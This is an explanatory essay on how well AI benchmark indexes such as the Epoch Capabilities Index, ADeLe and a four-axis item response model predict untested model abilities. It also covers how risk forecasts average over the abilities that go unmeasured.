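Ho and colleagues tested whether a capability index built from many benchmarks predicts a result from outside that collection. They used about 60% of the models in METR's time-horizon data to fit a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. A forecaster can therefore learn something from the index about an ability it does not include, and usually learns more from it than from one benchmark.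 Some of the 85% must come from comparing models of different ages.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers raise their scores on well-known benchmarks without improving their models as much elsewhere. They estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that they do not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to about two or three months of progress at the recent rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a difference of that size, so the test did not establish that the effect exists. The test also could not detect whether a developer had neglected an ability that neither group of benchmarks measures.

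### What the index omits

The formula contains one capability number for each model, so two models with the same number have the same expected score on every benchmark. Any real difference between them appears only as prediction error. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and acknowledge that it cannot fully describe what a model can do. The prediction errors show some specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

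The uncertainty range that Epoch AI publishes with each index value describes only how precisely the scores determine the model's capability, C, so it does not cover this problem.

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index from benchmarks in a single field. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. The model's mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but its other results are lower. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can have a low general index and still be very good in its own field.

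Ho and colleagues list several other limits. Their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and many are unlike real work. The index leaves out speed and price. Its scores come from the original testers' setups, which may differ from a real user's. It also uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

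The distances on the scale also depend on the choice of curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that gains from 27% to 50% and from 50% to 73% each count as one unit only because the logistic curve makes them equal. Ho and colleagues tried straight lines with limits at 0% and 100% instead, and these fitted the scores about as well. The ranking of models is more reliable than the gaps between them. According to the essay, the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so most of its information is in the order.

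### What is left after the general factor

Principal component analysis is a way to look for a second dimension without assuming the logistic formula. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If all the benchmarks measured one ability plus noise, the first component would be large and the rest no larger than chance would produce.

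Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, as one would expect from a general factor.

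The second component, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness", had positive weights for benchmarks on which a model operates a computer, does office tasks or builds a factory in a video game. It had negative weights for benchmarks on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

The second component is a weaker finding than its name suggests. Epoch AI tested whether each component was real by comparing its size with that of the corresponding component in random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than its random counterpart, but the second was only borderline. Its label has somewhat better support, because a colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern of benchmark weights as typical of Claude, and the ranking of the models was consistent with that.

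Many of the scores in the analysis are estimates, because principal component analysis needs a complete table and most models have not taken most benchmarks. For each missing score, a program found the five models with the most similar known results and averaged their scores on that benchmark, giving closer matches more weight. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it misses any unusual strength or weakness the model has on that benchmark. The procedure could therefore make models look more alike than they are. It could also spread a chance resemblance among a few models across several benchmarks and strengthen a weak component.

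Later results support the idea that Claude models have a distinct profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the models' indexes in these two fields with their general index. The advantage in software engineering appeared in most generations. The weakness in mathematics was shrinking, and was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. This comparison doesn't use the filled-in table, so it is separate evidence, although many of the underlying scores are the same.

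A first component with half the variance also indicates weaker correlations than the median of 0.73. If n benchmarks all correlated with one another at r, the first component would hold

(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

of the variance. Twelve benchmarks at 0.79 would give 81%, and Zhu found 79.4%. With a few dozen benchmarks, a share of one half corresponds to an average correlation slightly below 0.5. Epoch AI's component analysis included a wider mix of benchmarks than its correlation study, with scores from many different testers, and this probably explains much of the gap. An untested ability may resemble the more unusual benchmarks in that mix, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

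### The residual spread among models with equal scores

The correlation between a tested and an untested ability can be used to estimate the residual spread, which is how much the untested ability still varies among models with the same scores. The calculation assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and measures each in standard deviations from the average model, so about two thirds of models lie within one standard deviation of the average. It also assumes that the two abilities have a typical correlation of r = 0.68, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks from different categories.

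If a model's score is s standard deviations above average, the best estimate of its untested ability is 0.68s. The residual spread around that estimate is

√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.73.

Knowing a model's score reduces the spread in the untested ability by about a quarter, from 1 standard deviation to 0.73. For two models with equal scores, the difference in that ability has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.73, or about 1.04, so they would differ by more than one standard deviation about a third of the time.

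More benchmarks help, but only up to a point. Suppose that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.68, including each tested ability with the untested one. Scores on n benchmarks then explain

nr² / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of the variance in the untested ability. The residual spread is the square root of the share that they leave unexplained.

| Benchmarks with known scores | Variance explained in the untested ability | Residual spread | Standard deviation of the difference between two models with equal scores |
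|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 46% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 68% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few benchmarks. With unlimited benchmarks, a forecaster would know the general factor exactly, but 32% of the variance in the untested ability is unrelated to it, so the spread could not fall below √0.32, or about 0.57. Extra questions of the same kind add even less than extra benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) cites research in which a small subset of a benchmark's questions closely predicted the full score.

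The fit of the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough check on these figures. If the index explains 71% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the remaining spread is √0.29, or 0.54 standard deviations. At 81%, it is 0.44. These values are similar to the limit in the table or somewhat lower, as expected, since the index is built partly from the scores it predicts.

Even with a residual spread of 0.73, the score is highly informative about extreme abilities. If a harmful task requires an untested ability two standard deviations above average, then under the same assumptions a model with an average score has about a 0.3% chance of having it. A model whose score is two standard deviations above average has about a 19% chance. The higher score makes the ability roughly 60 times as likely, but about four out of five models with that score would still lack it.

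### Where the assumptions fail

The 0.68 is a rank correlation, but treating it as an ordinary correlation changes the result little. With normal distributions, it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70, which would lower the residual spread from 0.73 to 0.72.

Noise in the scores matters more, and makes the residual spread look too large. A model's scores on two benchmarks can differ by luck, so the correlation between scores is lower than the correlation between the abilities behind them. If chance accounted for 10% of the variance in each score, a correlation of 0.68 between scores would mean a correlation of 0.76 between abilities. The residual spread would then be 0.66 if the tested ability were known exactly.

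Adjusting for release date and model size makes a score look less informative. With Kearns's adjusted correlation of 0.48, the residual spread would be 0.88 standard deviations, so knowing one score would remove only an eighth of the uncertainty. However, a standard deviation is smaller among models of the same size than across all models, so a spread of 0.88 among same-sized models need not be a wider gap in actual performance than 0.73 across all models. The adjustment mainly shows that a score is a poorer guide to which of several similar models is most capable at something else.

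The correlation also depends on which ability is untested. The 0.68 figure is a median across existing benchmarks, and people tend to build tests that are easy to score and that separate current models. Epoch AI found that its index's correlations with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, which correspond to residual spreads of 0.89 and 0.28. These benchmarks are all inputs to the index, so an ability outside it could correlate even less. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, although few models had taken both.

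The lower limit of 0.57 applies only if all the known benchmarks are equally related to the untested ability. A single benchmark that correlates at 0.9 with that ability would reduce the residual spread to 0.44, which is lower than any number of general benchmarks could bring it. A forecaster worried about a particular task therefore gains more from a test that resembles it than from another ten general benchmarks.

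The assumption of a normal distribution has the least support. Scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and models bunch together at both ends. When Ho and colleagues checked the errors from their fit, three of four statistical tests rejected a normal distribution. Departures from a normal distribution hardly affect the typical difference between two models, but they can greatly change the chance that a model exceeds a high threshold. The 0.73 is therefore a reasonable rough figure, but the 0.3% and 19% are much less reliable.

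### One ability or many

The calculation uses the correlations without explaining them, and their cause affects how far they can be trusted for an untested task. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that are good at many things, so developers improve many abilities at the same time. The general factor would look much the same in both worlds.

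Psychologists have argued about this in people for more than a century. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests correlate, and proposed that a general intelligence causes this. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes general intelligence as a summary of the correlations from general intelligence as their cause. The figures for language models establish only that their scores correlate. Shared abilities are a plausible cause here too, since developers train their models on much of the same internet text.

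The history of language models is the best evidence for one underlying ability. Early large models learned only to predict the next word in fairly unselected web text, yet they surpassed systems that researchers had built for particular language tasks. Their developers had not worked on each of those tasks separately, so some general improvement must have carried over. Krakauer still found the general factor after removing the effect of release dates, which fits this explanation. But the factor could also arise because, at any given time, some developers have more money, data and computing power than others and can improve more abilities at once.

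Other evidence suggests that models have many separate abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and for several generations its Claude models were weaker at mathematics than at coding. Epoch AI regards this unevenness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks to be stronger evidence. If practice at one task improved all the others, developers would have less reason to buy training material for each industry. But the spending would also make sense if specialised practice were the quickest way to raise a general ability. Claude's mathematics gap has since narrowed, which could mean either that Anthropic trained harder on mathematics or that its models became better at everything.

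The general factor may also be weaker among newer models. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance in scores for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. The first group had eight models and the second only four, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still had one dominant factor. With linear methods, Zhu could predict scores on a benchmark slightly better from several factors than from one, but with methods based on decision trees, one factor predicted them better.

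A third possible explanation is model size. A bigger model with more training data may improve at many separate skills at once because the data contain examples of all of them. Scores would then rise together even if no single ability caused it and developers did not work on each skill in turn. Kearns's results are consistent with this for the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The correlation would extend to an untested skill if the training data covered it, but might not otherwise.

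A benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data could help decide between the explanations. If scores on it still followed the general factor, the case for one ability would be stronger. Epoch AI sees two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known examples may give a false impression of how often scores fail to carry over.

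The two explanations lead to different expectations about an untested task. If models have one underlying ability, a higher general index would raise the estimate for any task, even one that no developer has thought about, and two models with equal indexes would probably perform about equally well. If models have many separate abilities, the correlations among existing benchmarks would apply mainly to skills that developers train for. A model could then have a high index and be poor at a task that no customer pays for. A model could also be exceptionally good at a task its developer had worked on, but this would barely affect its index if no benchmark measured that task.

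The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, which added 34 of them to calculate a separate Cyber ECI. Anyone who uses the general index to estimate a model's skill at attacking software has to assume that this skill rises with the skills the index tests. The assumption is plausible under either explanation, because attacking software draws on coding and developers train heavily for coding. It would be harder to defend for a skill that isn't closely related to a commercially valuable one.

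## Describing a model by several abilities instead of one number

Two models with the same value on the Epoch Capabilities Index have the same expected score on every benchmark. If each model had separate values for, say, mathematics and office work, their expected scores could differ. Researchers who describe models this way have to decide which abilities to include and how to estimate each from test results. Some have inferred the abilities from the scores, and others have defined them in advance.

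### Why early studies found different abilities

Factor analysis is the usual way to find abilities in a table of scores. It estimates a few underlying factors that would explain why scores on some tests rise and fall together, and how strongly each test depends on each factor. In two early studies of language models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, while Ilić (2023) found one general factor.

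Kearns describes a later attempt by Ilić and Gignac (2024) to sort tests into categories from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. The categories did not fit the scores of 591 models. The scores instead fit a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative to factor analysis, attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of models and tests. If all the models in a sample are equally good at something, their scores on it don't vary, and factor analysis cannot detect it. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones raises the correlations between tests, much as mixing old and new models does, and so makes a general factor look more dominant. Separate factors are easier to find among models of similar size.

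The tests probably explain the difference between the two studies better than the range of models does, because Burnell and colleagues' sample ran from 410 million to 530 billion parameters and still produced three factors. Burnell and colleagues included tests of predicting ordinary text, which formed a factor of their own, while Ilić and Gignac relied mostly on MMLU, whose exams share one format. Chance may also have contributed, because with only 29 models, two tests whose true correlation is 0.56 could easily show one anywhere from 0.24 to 0.77.

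### Combining factors with model size

Kearns's Oxford thesis is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named for. A mathematics benchmark has construct validity if its scores agree with those on other mathematics benchmarks, and agree less with scores on history quizzes. Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis is a poor way to check this for language models. Larger models do better at almost everything, so a factor may just measure size.

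The thesis therefore combines factor analysis with a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. Each model has five abilities, and each ability depends on the model's number of parameters:

ability = w × log(parameters) + the model's own deviation.

The score on a task is a weighted sum of the abilities, after a transformation that allows for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between ability and score:

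transformed score = L₁ × ability₁ + … + L₅ × ability₅ + error.

Kearns estimated the weights from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning questions and puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis of these scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In the combined model, which transforms the scores and includes model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded from this change that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. But a version with the transformation and without size also broke up the dominant factor, with an almost identical split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of abilities a study finds can therefore depend on how it scales the scores.

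To test prediction, Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden task to estimate how those scores depended on the abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for an earlier method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that uses principal components as abilities, and 3.56 for size alone.

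The thesis claims higher accuracy than the earlier method, but the evidence is weak. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 64% of the time, and roughly 70% of the gap came from a single task. Both methods also use five numbers per model, so the comparison doesn't show whether five abilities predict better than one index. Predictions from size alone were much less accurate, but size is a crude summary of a model, and it explained only 12% to 52% of the variance in individual tasks.

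### Four abilities in the Epoch index

A 2026 extension of the Epoch index more directly compares using one ability with using four. It is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best estimate. Its developers wanted to put people and models on the same scales. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score can't rank these people above the models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

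The extension uses multidimensional item response theory. Item response theory comes from educational testing and predicts success from a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty. The multidimensional version gives each test-taker several abilities, here θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark a weight for each of them:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d))).

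The weights are a₁ to a₄, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25% on an exam with four options per question. In a simple example with two abilities and no guessing, one model has abilities of 2 and 0, and another has 0 and 2. Both have an expected score of 50% on a benchmark with a weight of 1 for each ability and a difficulty of 2. On a benchmark that depends only on the first ability, with a weight of 1 and a difficulty of 0, their expected scores are 88% and 50%. A one-number index fitted to the first benchmark would give both models the same value, so it would not show this difference.

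Estimating four abilities was difficult because only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker. In early attempts, repeated runs of the same program produced different sets of axes, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, with similar rules for other groups of people, and they expected each new model in a family to improve on the last unless the data showed otherwise. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, although four of them placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently on one axis.

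| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Abstract puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology exams | Hard academic questions |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | Long tasks with many steps |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Older, mostly saturated tests |

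The names of the axes can mislead. On the science axis, the best models score above every group of people, including committees of experts, but the benchmarks behind it mostly reward broad recall. Experts score 43% on the chemistry exam and the best model scores 81%, but this isn't evidence that the model would be better at running a research project.

When the researchers left out individual scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-ability version beat the one-ability version by about 1,000 points on their measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33. The extra assumptions contributed only about 107 points, so most of the gain came from having more abilities. Part of the gain probably came from including people, whose scores a single number fits especially badly, so the gain among AI models alone could be much smaller.

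The test also covers only gaps in the existing table. The model and benchmark for each missing score usually had other scores, so the program could estimate the benchmark's weights from those. For a new task with no scores, someone would have to guess how much it depends on each ability.

### ADeLe: rating the tasks first

A method that describes tasks independently of models' scores can avoid this problem. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) chose the abilities in advance and rated how much of each a question demands. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

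Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can meet the demand at each level as at the level below. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description and three examples for each level. As a check, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale and settled large disagreements by discussion. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. They knew the project well, so independent raters might agree less with GPT-4o.

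Zhou and colleagues then estimate a model's ability on each scale. They group the questions by their level on that scale and drop those that make a higher demand on any other scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 questions. It answered 62% of them correctly. If a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so the ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also uses only the model's own results. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with the Epoch index, whose values can shift when Epoch AI adds other models or benchmarks.

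Two models with similar total scores can have quite different profiles. Llama-3.1-405B answered 68% of all questions correctly, and a DeepSeek-trained model with only 14 billion parameters answered 70%. Across the 15 models in the study, knowledge depended mainly on size, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logical and quantitative reasoning. The two models therefore probably had different strengths.

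The last step is to predict success on a new question by comparing its demands with the model's abilities. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its level on the second scale is too low.

For their main results, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, for each model instead of making this comparison. Each forest learned to predict whether its model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The results therefore show how useful the ratings are, but support the ability estimates only indirectly.

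Zhou and colleagues compared this predictor with two others that work from the question's text. One uses word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other is a fine-tuned language model. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

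| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned model separate successes from failures equally well, but the ratings are better calibrated. The ratings have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word vectors do no better than chance. However, the strongest models' results were harder to predict. On benchmarks left out of training, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that answered 84% of all questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the collection has too few questions that such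 models fail. Risk forecasters are usually most interested in the strongest models, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

Using a model's average score to predict its success on each question gives an AUROC of 0.5, because every question gets the same predicted chance of success. A single difficulty rating per question would probably beat this weak baseline, without any profile of abilities. The ADeLe Team reports that a single dimension predicts less well than several, but Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings were about as useful as the full set of 18. Some of the scales overlap heavily, so the full set contains much less than 18 separate pieces of information.

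These results are still the best evidence here that describing several demands helps to predict performance on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in the *Nature* version of their paper that factor studies such as Burnell's offer no comparable forecast. Users of those studies have to judge which factors a new task probably needs. But the ADeLe test measures how well a predictor identifies the questions one model will fail. It doesn't directly test whether two models with equal scores will differ on a new task in the way their profiles suggest.

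### Missing abilities and too few scores

A profile covers only the abilities that its tasks demand. The first version of ADeLe uses text questions whose answers a program can grade, and it includes few tasks in which a model has to act and adapt over many steps. If two tasks had identical ratings on all the scales, but one also required a model to keep track of a project for several days, ADeLe would predict the same chance of success for both. Models with identical profiles could still differ in this unmeasured ability to persist.

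The scales are also less reliable at the top, because ADeLe contains few questions at level 5 or above. An ability score beyond 5 is largely an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues keep the curves from levelling off by adding an artificial point at level 20, where they assume zero success, and giving it half the total weight in the fit. Current models are much stronger than o1, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions with harder tasks.

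The four-axis index has a different weakness. It adds the weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a model with abilities of 4 and −2 has the same expected score as a model with 1 and 1. This may be reasonable for an exam, but the first model could fail completely at a project that needs both abilities. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the program could not find a stable solution. A version between the two predicted less accurately. There is too little data for these results to show that strengths compensate for weaknesses in long projects.

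Estimating more abilities also takes more data. The four-axis index estimates four abilities per model from an average of about six scores, while a one-number index estimates only one. If a model had as many abilities as scores, the formula could usually match every score exactly, including the part due to luck, and its predictions for new tasks could be poor. This problem, called overfitting, may help explain why Zhu gained little or nothing by predicting scores from several factors instead of one.

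A small sample of models is a problem too, because the benchmark weights are themselves estimated from it. The three-factor model of Burnell and colleagues has 111 adjustable values by Kearns's formula, but the sample had only 29 language models. ADeLe avoids this problem by studying each model separately. Its full version needs answers to thousands of questions per model, but a shorter version gives nearly the same profiles.

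Supporters of profiles can reply that a profile at least shows which abilities lack evidence. In the four-axis index, none of the eight benchmarks that best define the legacy question answering axis has results for any frontier model, a gap that a single number would have hidden. The researchers left this axis out of their forecasts because new models' positions on it come almost entirely from the researchers' own assumptions. ADeLe likewise shows that its estimates for understanding other minds are based on only about 300 questions.

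The same approach can reveal gaps in the benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with the abilities their questions demand. For nine of them, the two had no abilities in common. A benchmark can fail this check because its questions all make similar demands, so failing doesn't mean the claimed ability is irrelevant. But a forecaster who assumed that such a benchmark measures what its name suggests would have overestimated the evidence.

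Describing a model by several abilities helps when a listed ability has no score, because a forecaster can see what is missing and widen the uncertainty or ask for a suitable test. It doesn't reveal an ability that nobody thought to list. A detailed profile could then make a forecaster more confident than the evidence justifies, especially if the harmful task depends on that ability.

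## How a risk forecast averages over unmeasured abilities

Any ability profile will lack scores for some abilities that matter for harm, so a forecaster who gives a risk figure has to assume something about them. The figure is a score-conditional risk estimate, meaning the estimated risk for a model with given scores. It is always some kind of average over the unmeasured abilities, even if the forecaster never calculated one.

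### Why one figure has to be an average

The premise is that risk depends on a model's whole capability profile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that strong reasoning does not guarantee reliable planning or execution, while several moderate abilities may be enough if someone combines them in a suitable workflow. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that looking at benchmark results in isolation ignores how abilities interact.

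Models with the same benchmark score can still differ in training data, reliability or skill at tasks the test leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that test conditions differ from real use, so benchmarks miss some risks in new domains and tasks.

If both premises are true, many profiles with different risks fit the same score. Anyone who gives one figure for that score has to combine those risks, which means giving each profile a weight. Even a forecaster who pictures a single typical model has chosen weights, namely 100% for that model's profile and zero for all the others. In symbols,

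E[R | s] = sum over profiles of R(profile) × P(profile | s).

Here s is the score, obtained in a stated test setup. R(profile) is the risk from a model with a particular profile, such as the chance that someone uses it to cause a certain harm within a year. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets can defend themselves, so the forecaster has to specify these too. The weight, P(profile | s), is the share of models with score s that have this profile or, if nobody knows that share, the probability that the forecaster assigns to the profile. The weights add up to 1. Multiplying each risk by its weight and adding the results gives E[R | s], the average risk at that score.

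This formula is the law of total expectation, a standard result in probability. The weights are hard to find, and a forecaster can easily leave them unstated. Implicit averaging means giving one risk figure for a score without saying how the models with that score differ or how much weight each kind received.

### A worked example

Suppose that half the models with a certain benchmark score are strong and half are weak. A harmful project consists of steps that the benchmark does not test. A strong model succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. For any given model, success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The risk, R, is the probability that the project succeeds.

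The correct method is to calculate the risk for each kind of model and then average the results. A forecaster might instead average the two step rates first, which gives 0.6, and then calculate the risk as if every model had that rate. The table compares the correct method with this shortcut.

| What the project requires | Strong model | Weak model | Correct average | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
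| One step | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Four steps that must all succeed | 0.656 | 0.008 | 0.332 | 0.130 |
| One success in four attempts | 0.9999 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.974 |

The shortcut gives less than half the correct figure if all four steps must succeed, and too high a figure if one success in four attempts is enough. The step rates and their average are the same in both cases.

The error changes direction because the shortcut assumes all models succeed equally often, when the strong ones have most of the successes. It underestimates the chance of completing a project that needs four successes in a row, since a strong model often completes all four. It overestimates the chance when a project needs only one success, because a strong model's extra successes don't help and 24% of weak models fail at every attempt.

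With two steps or attempts, the error equals the variance of the step rate among models. Each kind of model has a rate 0.3 away from the average of 0.6, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The correct probability that both steps succeed is 0.6² + 0.09 = 0.45, but the shortcut gives 0.36. The correct probability of at least one success in two attempts is 0.84 − 0.09 = 0.75, but the shortcut gives 0.84.

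By Jensen's inequality, averaging p, the success rate per step, before calculating the probability of four successes gives too low a result, because p⁴ curves upwards. The same shortcut gives too high a result for the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which curves downwards. Averaging before or after the calculation gives the same result if the relationship is a straight line, as it is for one step, or if all the models have the same rate.

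Many projects have several necessary steps and allow some retries at each. If users can try each of the four steps twice, and can tell when a step has failed, the correct average is 0.514 and the shortcut gives 0.498, because the error from requiring several steps and the error from allowing retries nearly cancel. With four tries per step, the correct average is 0.667 and the shortcut gives 0.901. A forecaster cannot tell whether the shortcut is too high or too low without knowing how the project works.

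The differences also have to be between models rather than between steps. If every model succeeded with probability 0.9 at two of the steps and 0.3 at the other two, the average step rate would still be 0.6, but the probability of completing all four would be only 0.073. The shortcut would then overstate the risk of a project whose steps must all succeed.

### The same effect in test results

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, shows both errors in real data, although there the success rates vary between tasks and not between models. In one setting, an Opus model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It passed six tasks every time, 11 sometimes and eight never. Averaged over the tasks, the chance that two attempts at the same task both passed was 32.7%.

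If all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, that figure would imply a success rate of about 57% per attempt. The model would then have passed all eight attempts on about 1% of the tasks and at least one attempt on 99.9%. The actual figures were 24% and 68%. A Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once, two more than Opus, but passed no task all eight times. As *Bank-World* notes, these statistics predict new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the conditions stay the same.

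*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed budget on repeated attempts, writes the probability of at least one success in k attempts as

1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where p varies from problem to problem. If p varies from model to model instead, the formula gives the 0.880 in the example. The shortcut's relative error in the probability of failure grows with the number of attempts. After ten attempts, the correct probability that all have failed is 1.4%, while the shortcut gives 0.01%.

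The gap can be wider if some success rates are close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studies the case in which success rates near zero are common enough to follow a power law. The failure rate on any one problem then falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate over all problems falls only as a power of that number. For example, each doubling of the number of attempts might halve the average failure rate. A group of models with almost no chance of succeeding at a harmful task would have a similar effect on a risk forecast, because repeated attempts would add much less to the average risk than one would calculate from the average success rate.

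### Estimating one step at a time

A forecaster can still estimate the steps separately if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In the example, the first step succeeds with probability 0.60. A model that has completed it is more likely to be a strong one, so the probability of the second step rises to 0.75. The third and fourth steps have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.88. Multiplying the four unrounded figures gives 0.332, the correct average.

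SaferAI, a research organisation that builds models of AI risk, asks experts for estimates of this kind. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities of steps that must all succeed, each estimated on the assumption that the previous steps have succeeded. The method can therefore include the correction, but only if experts treat an earlier success as evidence of a stronger model. An expert who treats it only as the starting point for the next step would answer 0.6 four times, and the product would be 0.130.

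Forecasters could also ask experts directly how likely the whole project is to succeed. This would avoid multiplying the wrong numbers, but the experts would have to do the averaging in their heads, and readers could not check the weights they used.

### The reference population

A forecaster averages risk over a set of models, real or imagined, called the reference population. In the example, this population contains equal numbers of strong and weak models. Changing it can change the risk figure even if the score and the risk from each kind of model stay the same.

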